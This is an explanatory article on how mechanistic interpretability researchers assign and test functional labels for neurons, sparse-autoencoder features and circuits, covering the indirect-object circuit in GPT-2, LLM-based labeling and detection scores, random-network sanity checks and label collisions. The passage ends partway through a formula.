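# Validating the functional labels given to circuits and features in neural networks

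## What are features and circuits, and how do they get their labels?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining, and often altering, the activity inside it. Training sets the network's millions or billions of internal weights automatically, so nobody can look up what a given part is for. Researchers therefore divide the network into parts and write a short description of each one, such as "plural nouns" or "name mover head". These descriptions, called functional labels, state what a part detects, causes or does.

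In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide interpreting a network into three steps: decomposing it, describing what each part does, and validating the description. The second step produces a label, which is a hypothesis until someone validates it. They criticize the field for commonly treating hypotheses as conclusions.

### The parts of a transformer

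Most of this work now concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of a residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every layer adds something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out a normalisation step, as

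$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part has made its addition. The content of the stream at any depth is therefore the starting vector plus the sum of everything that earlier parts have added, and an analyst can ask what any single part put in.

The attention term is a sum over several attention heads, which carry information from one position to another. A head compares a query vector from the current position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, and converts the matches into weights that add up to one. These weights, called the attention pattern, show where the head "looks". The head then uses them to average the value vectors from those positions, and "writes" to the current stream by adding a transformed version of the average. Separate sets of learned matrices determine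 where a head looks and what it writes, so a head that looks at a name could write almost anything about it.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It expands the stream's vector into a larger set of neurons, passes each neuron's value through a nonlinear function, and projects the result back into the stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probability that each token comes next.

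Attention heads, neurons and MLP layers are components, which the architecture fixes before training begins. A network can be drawn as a graph in which each component is a node and each route by which one component influences another is an edge. A circuit is a part of that graph that researchers think is responsible for some behaviour.

### Why single neurons resist labels

Much early work labeled individual neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context, so no short phrase can label it accurately.

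The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented more of them, with some interference. Five directions spaced evenly around a circle lie 72 degrees apart, so reading one of them while only its neighbour is active gives a false signal of cos 72°, or about 0.31. If the two features seldom occur together, the network rarely has to separate a real signal from a false one, so representing the extra features is worth the interference. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language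 models as a hypothesis, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with more than enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

If features lie along directions that no single neuron matches, one can try to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small auxiliary network that does this for the activations $h$ at one place in the model. Its encoder computes a long list of feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from them:

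$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{out}}z + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is one feature's direction, with its length held at one. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

in which the first term punishes poor reconstruction and the second, the sum of the feature activations times a constant, pushes most of them to zero.

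Suppose a place in the network has two neurons and a dictionary of three features, with directions (0.6, 0.8), (−1, 0) and (0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three directions, and every bias is zero. For the activation $h$ = (1.28, 1.54), the encoder computes 2.00, −1.28 and −0.46, and ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving $z$ = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). This differs from $h$ by (0.08, −0.06), a squared error of 0.01. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the sparsity term adds 0.2, so the loss is 0.21.

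Suppose the first feature stands for city names and the third for dates. Each raises the first neuron by 0.6 per unit, so that neuron responds to both cities and dates, while the SAE represents them as separate features. The penalty also shrinks activations. Lowering the first feature's activation from 2 to 1.95 would reduce the loss slightly, even though the city name is just as present. Later variants avoid this shrinkage, for instance by keeping only the $k$ largest activations and dropping the penalty.

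Real dictionaries are much larger. One of the SAEs that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* had 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with fewer than 60 active at once. The features never reconstruct an activation exactly, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write each activation as a sum of features plus an error term. When they removed the error terms from the residual stream, the model's performance fell severely. Some of what the network uses is therefore not captured by any feature in the dictionary and gets no label.

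### Removing and swapping activations

Researchers can observe which inputs coincide with the activity of part of a network, but to find out what that part contributes, they change it and run the model again. The simplest change is ablation, which removes the part's contribution by setting its output to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over a collection of texts (mean ablation). Mean ablation is usually better because zero has no special meaning inside a network and later layers may depend on the part's typical output.

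Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on another input. The procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* by Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
3. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation, say the output of one MLP layer, with the saved value.
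4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
5. Repeat for every other part of interest.

Ablating that MLP layer would disturb everything it handles, including the language of the sentence and the fact that it concerns a location. Patching is more precise because it disturbs only what differs between the two prompts. But this also means that patching a part that deals with something the prompts share will have no effect.

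The direction of the swap also affects what the experiment tests. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one (denoising) tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one (noising) tests whether the behaviour depends on that activation. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, denoising either one restores it, but noising only one has no effect because the other still works. If both heads are needed, noising either one disrupts the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

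Most studies measure the output by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here Logit("Rome") − Logit("Paris"). A difference of 3 makes "Rome" about 20 times as probable as "Paris", because $e^3 \approx 20$. If the difference is +3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and +1.8 after a denoising patch, the patch has recovered 4.8 of the 6 units that separate the two runs. Anything that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the measure partly because it reveals components that push against the right answer, and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) notes that plain probability can miss these.

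In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) use one formula to measure the effects of both ablation and patching. They compare a chosen measure on a normal run with the same measure when the experimenter forces a part to some other value, and they call the difference the part's indirect effect. They warn that the choice of that other value strongly affects which parts look important, because setting a part to zero reveals different kinds of parts than giving it a value from another input.

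### The circuit for indirect objects

The field has used one circuit as a test case since 2022, when Wang, Variengien and colleagues published *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The mean logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it because a one-token answer is easy to score and the existing circuit can be used for comparison.

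A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining one. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out this simple procedure. In the table, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where they look | Job in the proposed circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | from each token to the one before | note at "went" that "John" came just before |
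| Duplicate token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | from the second "John" to the first | signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | from the second "John" to "went" | give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | from the final "to" to the second "John" | turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | from the final "to" to "Mary" | copy "Mary" to the output |
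| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | from the final "to" to "Mary" | lower the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | varies | take over when the name movers are absent |

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the logits. They used path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that replaces a head's output only along its route to one chosen destination. The replacement values came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The researchers also used these sentences for mean ablations, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice, which is true of all of them.

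By patching the direct routes to the logits, the researchers found three heads whose replacement caused a large drop in logit difference. On average, these heads placed 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", which suggested that they find the right name and copy it. Two further checks supported the claim that they copy. The more strongly a head attended to a name, the more it wrote in the direction of that name's logit (correlation above 0.81). When the researchers passed name tokens through the heads' writing matrices alone, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They therefore called these heads "name movers". The two "negative name movers" attend to names in the same way but lower the logit of whichever name they attend to.

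Patching the routes into the name movers' queries identified four heads that help make the name movers look at "Mary" and not at "John". Replacing the output of all four moved the name movers' attention towards the first "John". The label "S-inhibition" describes the heads' normal effect, which is to reduce attention to the subject of the sentence (S), here "John". Further experiments separated two signals in the heads' output, the identity of the repeated name and its position, and the position signal had more than twice as much effect.

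The four S-inhibition heads look at the second "John", so something must already have recorded there that the name is a repeat. Of the four heads with the largest effect on that record, two look back at the first "John". Wang and colleagues called these duplicate token heads after finding that they also look back at earlier copies in strings of random tokens. The other two look at the word after the first "John". That is the signature of an induction head, a type already known from earlier work: given a sequence A B … A, it looks at B and raises the probability that B comes next. On repeated random strings the two heads did both of these things. (The remaining heads in these two classes, with more diffuse attention, turned up in a separate analysis.)

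Then the researchers knocked out all three name movers at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over. The eight with the largest effect after the knockout were labeled backup name movers. Four of them behave much like name movers, two copy both names, one prefers the first "John", and one follows the second. The label indicates when these heads matter but gives little information about what each one does.

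The evidence for the seven names is thus uneven, as Wang and colleagues acknowledged. They did not have time to examine the weights of the duplicate token heads to see whether these heads detect repeats and copy a position. They also did not work out how the induction heads in this circuit supply a pointer to a position instead of the usual guess at the next token. They set the MLP layers aside, although removing all the MLP layers after the first made the model unable to do the task.

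### Who writes the phrase

People wrote the IOI labels by hand, from patching results and attention patterns. That does not scale to an SAE with a hundred thousand features, so researchers now use language models for much of the work. Paulo and colleagues run 10 million tokens of text through the model being studied and record when each feature is active. For each feature, they show Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which the feature fired, with the active tokens and their strengths marked. Llama then generates a phrase as the label. One feature fired on snippets that included "quickly circle back", "forced to retreat" and "a return of responsibility", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". This costs about $200 per million features. A second model then scores each label by using it to guess which texts activate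 the feature.

The label depends on which snippets are used to write it. Using only those with the strongest activations gives short, specific labels that often don't fit the weaker cases. Drawing snippets evenly from every level of activation can give a label too broad to mean much. Paulo and colleagues found that random sampling covers a more diverse set of cases, but sometimes covers the strongest ones less well.

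Labels can also come from a feature's effect on the model's output. Multiplying the feature's direction by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' logits it raises, and a person or a model can name the theme those tokens share. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this method captures only the feature's direct effect on the output and misses its effects through later layers. Steering, in which a researcher amplifies the feature and reads what the model then writes, also captures those indirect effects.

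Patching results are a third basis for labels. Marks and colleagues looked for features that affect whether a model follows "The girls that the teacher sees" with "has" or "have", and annotated each feature according to what activates it or what it leads the model to predict. They sorted the features into noun number detectors, detectors for the start and end of the relative clause, and features that distinguish verb forms. To keep the annotation manageable, they chose small circuits, with 86 nodes in the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M and 223 in Gemma 2 2B. By their measure, each circuit accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance, so the annotations leave out most of how the model does the task.

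A newer method labels features without reading examples. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features directly. It beat every baseline by a wide margin and outperformed other models trained for the same task, including the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

### Three things a label can mean

People who label the same feature "plural nouns" can mean different things. They may mean that plural nouns activate the feature, which is a claim about inputs. They may mean that increasing the feature's activation makes the model more likely to produce words that go with plurals, which is a claim about effects. Or they may mean that the feature has a role in a task, such as passing the information that the subject is plural to later parts of the model when it chooses between "has" and "have". This third claim includes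 something of the other two, but also specifies a task and the feature's place in the chain of parts that carries it out.

One of these claims can hold for a component when another does not. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. They argue that we should expect more such features, because predicting when one fires would require approximating everything the model has computed up to that point, while its effect on the output may follow a simple pattern. The induction heads in the IOI circuit attend to the same positions as other induction heads, so the familiar description of their attention is correct, but the circuit uses their output for a different purpose.

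The head names in the IOI circuit include all three kinds of label. "Duplicate token head" describes what a head attends to, "S-inhibition head" describes its effect on other heads, and "name mover head" describes its whole function, from finding the name to copying it. Anyone who reads all seven names as the same kind of claim will assume that some are supported by evidence that nobody collected.

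Accurate labels matter because people act on them. According to Sharkey and colleagues, people hope to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, control what the systems do, and predict how they will behave in untested situations. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. It may be responding to toxicity or merely to the mention of a particular demographic group, and only the response to toxicity is likely to generalise safely. People also rely on labels to understand explanations of a model's answers. Barez and colleagues describe diagrams that trace a single answer through a network of features, and a person follows the mechanism by reading the features' automatically written descriptions.

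Marks and colleagues used human interpretations of features to edit a classifier. It was trained to tell professors from nurses on data containing only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. A person inspected the features that the classifier relied on, judged which ones concerned gender rather than profession, and ablated those. The classifier then generalised better to female professors and male nurses. No labelled examples showed which signal was intended, so the edit depended on the person's interpretation of each feature, and a misinterpretation would have led them to ablate the wrong features.

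## Does a feature's label predict when the feature is active?

If the label "plural nouns" describes a feature's inputs, the feature should be active on plural nouns and inactive elsewhere. To test this, researchers give a judge, normally a language model, the label but not the feature's activity, and ask it where the feature is active. The label's score is the judge's success rate, and these scores are now researchers' main evidence that SAE features are interpretable.

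### From a label to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first version in 2023, in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 write labels for neurons in GPT-2. GPT-4 then read each label and "simulated" the neuron, predicting how active it would be on every token of a text. If $a_i$ is the real activation on token $i$ and $s_i$ the simulated one, the simulation score is the Pearson correlation between them:

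$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

A bar over a variable denotes its average. Suppose a feature responds to the American football position "tight end", and its activations on the tokens "Patriots", "tight", "end" and "Rob" are 0, 6, 9 and 1. A judge predicts 0, 8, 8 and 0. Both lists average 4, and the correlation is $56/\sqrt{54\times 64}$, or about 0.95. Halving the predictions would give the same correlation, because correlation doesn't depend on their scale.

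Simulation is expensive because the judge must make a prediction for each token. Paulo and colleagues argued that it is unnecessary for SAE features because they are inactive on almost all tokens, so a label that separates active from inactive cases captures most of the variation. They estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 with their yes-or-no method, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation and $18,700 for the token-by-token form.

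In the yes-or-no method, called detection, the judge reads the label and five short texts at a time and decides which ones activate the feature. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 active texts, ten from each tenth of the feature's activation distribution, and 100 inactive ones. The score is the share of correct answers. With equal numbers of both kinds, this is

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\left(\frac{\text{active texts accepted}}{\text{all active texts}}+\frac{\text{inactive texts rejected}}{\text{all inactive texts}}\right)$$

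The judge's instructions include a demonstration with the label "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The table shows the demonstration's five texts, shortened, with the correct answers. The probabilities are invented to show how scoring works.

| Text | Active? | Judge's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| "Patriots tight end Rob Gronkowski" | yes | 0.95 |
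| "names of months used in The Lord of the Rings" | no | 0.02 |
| "LSU defensive end Isaiah Washington" | no | 0.70 |
| "generally not eligible for ads" | no | 0.01 |
| "tackle Byron Bell at tackle and guard" | yes | 0.80 |

If a probability above 0.5 counts as a "yes", the judge gets four of the five right, a plain accuracy of 0.8. The one mistake is understandable, since a defensive end is also a football position and the label doesn't exclude it.

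Other studies score the same answers by the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that the judge gives a randomly chosen active text $t^+$ a higher probability $J$ than a randomly chosen inactive text $t^-$:

$$\text{AUC}=\Pr\big[J(t^+)>J(t^-)\big]$$

with ties counting half. In the table, both active texts outrank all three inactive ones, so the AUC is 1.0. The same label and the same judge therefore earn 0.8 by one formula and a perfect score by the other, and two studies' scores are comparable only if they use the same one. Guessing gives 0.5 by either formula.

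Fuzzing applies the same idea to single tokens. The judge sees texts with some words marked and decides whether the marked words activate the feature. With the football label, marks around "tight end" are correct, and marks around "defensive" and "to the" are wrong.

A label can do well on one test and badly on the other. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 9B whose label, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. Once a verb was marked, the judge could tell it was the right sort of verb, but such verbs are so common that the label didn't help the judge pick out the texts that activated the feature.

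Across the features that Paulo and colleagues tested, the median label scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while labels assigned at random scored 0.51 on both. Human ratings of how well 81 labels fitted their texts broadly agreed with the automatic scores, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. So the scores measure something about the fit between label and text.

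### How a poor label can score well

A label's score depends heavily on which active texts the judge sees. Researchers usually run simulation on a mixture of a feature's strongest texts and random ones, because testing hundreds of texts per feature would cost too much. This can hide what a label misses in texts that activate the feature more weakly. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that fires most strongly on buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A label written from its strongest texts described only that sense, and scored 0.74 on detection over the feature's whole range. A label written from the whole range also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93.

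Detection did expose the opposite fault, a label that was too vague because it was written from texts sampled across the whole range of activation strengths. For another feature, a label of this kind, about prepositions and articles, scored 0.54, while a label about food and leftovers, written from the texts that activated the feature most strongly, scored 0.89.

The choice of inactive texts matters at least as much. Most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random inactive text usually has nothing in common with the active ones. Suppose a feature fires on "Paris" only in passages about fashion, but its label is "mentions of Paris". Few random texts mention Paris, so the judge correctly predicts that the feature is inactive on nearly all of them. The label therefore scores well, even though it would wrongly predict that the feature is active in every passage on Parisian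 politics.

Testing on equal numbers of active and inactive texts also hides how often a label would lead to false positives in ordinary text. If a feature is active in one text in a thousand, and a judge using its label accepts 90% of the active texts and 2% of the inactive ones, the judge scores 0.94 on 100 of each. But among 100,000 ordinary texts, the judge would accept 90 of the 100 active texts and 1,998 of the 99,900 inactive ones, so only about 4% of the accepted texts would activate the feature.

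Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatically written labels tend to be too broad and fail to capture features with several meanings. They propose looking for counterexamples among sentences that closely resemble those that activate the feature but leave it inactive. For the invented Paris feature, these would include sentences about Parisian politics. Such close negatives were more effective at exposing faulty labels, and a label that fails on them can be narrowed and tested again.

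Counterexamples matter most for labels that name something abstract. A detection test for a "reasoning" feature might compare its activity on step-by-step solutions with its activity on ordinary text. But step-by-step solutions are full of phrases such as "Let us" and "Therefore", so a feature that responds only to those phrases would pass. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such features. If a behaviour takes many forms but reliably comes with one simple verbal cue, an SAE trained to produce sparse descriptions can preserve the cue and suppress the rest. The conference version, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, reports variants of strongly activating reasoning passages that suppress the feature, and concludes that SAEs can favour simple correlates of reasoning in the settings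 studied.

### Labels for random networks and random features

If high scores show that researchers have found what a network learned, a network that has learned nothing should get low scores. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They made several random versions of each model. For two of them, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. One of these versions also replaced the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, while the other kept the trained embeddings. A third version used the weights from before training began.

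They then trained an SAE at many layers of each version, had Llama 3.1 70B label 100 randomly chosen features per SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing and detection. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so repeated tokens had different vectors.

In Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance, which shows that the judge wasn't simply approving everything. The gap between trained and random networks was larger in the smallest model. This fits the earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues (2023) that label scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

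The features found in the random networks suggest an explanation. One fired on "trainers", another on "papers" and another on "Stark". A random network still turns a given token into the same vector each time, and enough of that regularity survives the random layers for an SAE to find it. The label "the word 'trainers'" would correctly describe when the first feature fires, even though the network learned nothing about trainers. The explainer sometimes failed to identify even such a simple pattern, and labeled the "Stark" feature "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

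Heap and colleagues found a difference between the networks by measuring how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, its entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activity equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it stayed lower and did not rise in the same way. Only the trained model had features that fired on many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Averaging the label scores hides these features. Heap and colleagues state that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing from trained networks.

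Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and made part of the SAE random. They worked mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features per SAE, and compared fully trained SAEs with three handicapped kinds:

- In the frozen decoder, the features' directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder learns when to activate them.
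- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when features activate stay random, and the SAE learns only activation thresholds and the decoder.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Labels scored 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for the fully trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

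In another experiment, SAEs were trained on artificial data with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features while reproducing 71% of the variance in the data. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its features are not the true ones.

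However, some of these "random" baselines still leave plenty of room for learning. A cosine of 0.8 with the starting direction allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If $u$ is the starting direction and $v$ is a useful direction at right angles to it, the SAE can learn $0.8u+0.6v$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with $v$. Freezing the decoder has little effect on label scores, because they depend only on when features fire, which the encoder determines.

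In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) demonstrated the last point while auditing SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a published SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each feature kept its pattern of activity but received another feature's direction. The average label score was 0.790 both before and after the shuffle. Replacing the SAE with a random one that had about as many features active at once lowered the score to 0.694, a drop many times larger than the variation between runs.

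Paulo and colleagues had found an even larger drop, from 0.74 on detection for a trained SAE to 0.54 for one with random, untrained weights. Label scores therefore do depend on whether an SAE has learned anything. But partly random SAEs and SAEs trained on random networks can score almost as well as ordinary ones, so a high average score is weak evidence that the features reflect what the language model learned. It also doesn't show whether a feature's direction has the effect its label suggests.

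### One label for many features

All these tests examine one feature at a time, and none checks whether the same label would fit another feature equally well. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) class successful predictions on unseen texts as moderate evidence for a label. For stronger evidence, they ask for difficult negatives and counterexamples, and for a label that distinguishes its feature from similar ones.

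McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often labels fail to distinguish features, using labels that Marks and colleagues wrote by hand for features of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M. The 722 features had only 235 different labels, and 593 of the features (82.1%) shared their label with at least one other. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features, at 18 combinations of layer and component. McCann calls this sharing of labels descriptive collision. It is the reverse of polysemanticity, in which one feature has several meanings.

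Each label covered 3.07 features on average. This average understates how many features share a given feature's label, because most features belong to the larger groups with a shared label. The fifteen largest groups are enough to raise the average group size above 20 when it is taken over features instead of labels.

To measure how much a label reveals about which feature it belongs to, McCann uses mutual information. Suppose somebody picks one of $N$ features at random. Identifying it takes $\log_2 N$ bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed if each one halves the possibilities. Now suppose that the person reveals the feature's label $a$, and that $n_a$ features carry it. Those features are equally likely, so $\log_2 n_a$ bits of uncertainty remain. A random feature has label $a$ with probability $n_a/N$, which makes the average remaining uncertainty

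$$H(F\mid A)=\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

and the information supplied by the label

$$I(F;A)=\log_2 N-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

If four features have the labels "plural nouns", "plural nouns", "he" and "she", it takes 2 bits to identify one of them. The labels "he" and "she" each identify a single feature, but "plural nouns" fits two, so telling them apart takes 1 more bit. Half the features have that label, so 0.5 bits remain on average and the labels supply 1.5.

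Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.50 bits of information. Its label provides 6.65 bits on average, or 70%. The remaining 2.85 bits are equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features ($2^{2.85}\approx 7.2$). The label "plural nouns", which 101 features share, accounts for $(101/722)\times\log_2 101\approx 0.93$ bits, almost a third of the remaining uncertainty.

The annotators' notes show that some features with the same label behave differently. Notes on "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages, and predicting "are" or "were". Only 70 of the 722 features have notes, but 39 of those notes contain qualifications, such as "mostly" or "except", that the labels leave out.

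McCann also offers a proof that detection scores cannot reveal collisions. Suppose features $f$ and $g$ have the same label and are active on exactly the same test texts. A detection score depends only on a feature's label and on which texts it is active on, so $f$ and $g$ get the same score.

The proof is valid but covers only the extreme case of features that fire on exactly the same texts. No description of when such features fire could distinguish them, so giving them the same label is not a mistake. Shared labels are a concern when the features fire on different texts, and those features can receive different scores. McCann acknowledges that identical activity is a strong assumption and argues that features with the same label probably have similar activity, but did not measure this.

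Ordinary detection should even catch some collisions. If a feature that fires on plural nouns only in algebra were labeled "plural nouns", the judge would accept many texts where the feature is inactive, because most passages contain plural nouns. Collisions between labels for rare things are harder to catch, for the same reason as in the Paris example.

McCann proposes a discrimination score to find them. For each feature $f$, the procedure first selects the $k$ features whose activity overlaps most with it. The measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, the number of texts on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. For each neighbour $g$, it then draws pairs of texts. In each pair, $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. The judge reads $f$'s label $E(f)$ and estimates how likely each text is to activate the feature:

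$$S_{\text{disc}}(f)=\frac1k\sum_{g}\Pr\big[J(t^+,E(f))>J(t^-,E(f))\big]$$

This score resembles the AUC, except that the negatives are texts that activate a similar feature. Suppose $f$ fires on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in chemistry. Given the label "plural nouns", the judge has no reason to prefer either text, so the label should score about 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" should score much higher. If two features fire on exactly the same texts, which is the only case the proof covers, the new score cannot be computed because there are no pairs to draw.

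McCann did not run the discrimination score on any features. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the judge would read 64 texts per feature, fewer than the 200 that Paulo and colleagues used for detection, though finding the neighbours takes extra work. McCann also suggests a correction that takes less work, which is to divide a label's detection score by the number of features that share the label. This would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to less than 0.01. But the correction would fail when labels differ only trivially in wording. The annotators labelled another 19 features "plural NPs" (noun phrases), which it would treat as a separate group.

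The 82.1% figure also may not hold for SAEs in general, because Marks and colleagues chose many of these features while studying how models match verbs to singular and plural subjects. We should therefore expect many features for plural nouns. Labels supply 80.9% of the possible information for Pythia but only 61.8% for Gemma, and McCann says this is largely because more of the Gemma features concern the same topic.

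The totals don't quite add up either. McCann starts with 470 Gemma features and 277 Pythia features and reports removing one duplicate, which would leave 746 features instead of 722.

The labels were also written by people and are short, averaging about three words. McCann expects different features to share a label more often when the labels are automatic, but did not check. Exact repeats may well be rarer among automatic labels, since the examples published by Paulo and colleagues often run to a dozen words or more. But longer labels aren't necessarily more specific. Paulo and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which a significant fraction of labels were too vague to tell apart features with similar directions. That is better evidence than the "plural nouns" count that automatic labels have this problem too, although it doesn't show how common the problem is.

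Shared labels don't always need fixing. A model may carry the same information through several layers, and McCann accepts that shared labels can then be informative about the model. The practical danger is that readers will take "the model uses the plural-noun feature" to refer to one particular feature when several share that label.

### How repeatable the scores are

Chanin's audit also measured how much label scores vary between runs on the same SAE. Five runs, each scoring 1,000 randomly chosen features, gave an average of 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004. From this, Chanin calculated that the scores of two SAEs must differ by more than 0.016 for a single run of each to distinguish them at the 95% level. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\times 0.004$, and the threshold is 2.78 times that because the standard deviation is estimated from five runs.

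By that standard, the gap of 0.03 that Korznikov and colleagues found between trained and partly random SAEs is small but probably real. But repeating a test on a finished SAE leaves out the variation that comes from training. Chanin therefore trained four very different SAEs and scored them repeatedly during training. The spread between their average label scores was only 1.8 times the fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next. For reconstruction error, the ratio was 14.2. Label scores could not reliably distinguish SAEs that were close variants of one design. Chanin still recommends reporting the scores, but notes that researchers can't check them against known features, as they can for some other tests by using artificial data.

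An average over 1,000 features can be stable even when the individual scores are not, because averaging that many independent errors shrinks them about 32-fold. Individual scores were the subject of a study by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They scored about 250 features in each experiment, on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while changing one part of the procedure at a time. Their main measure is the intraclass correlation,

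$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

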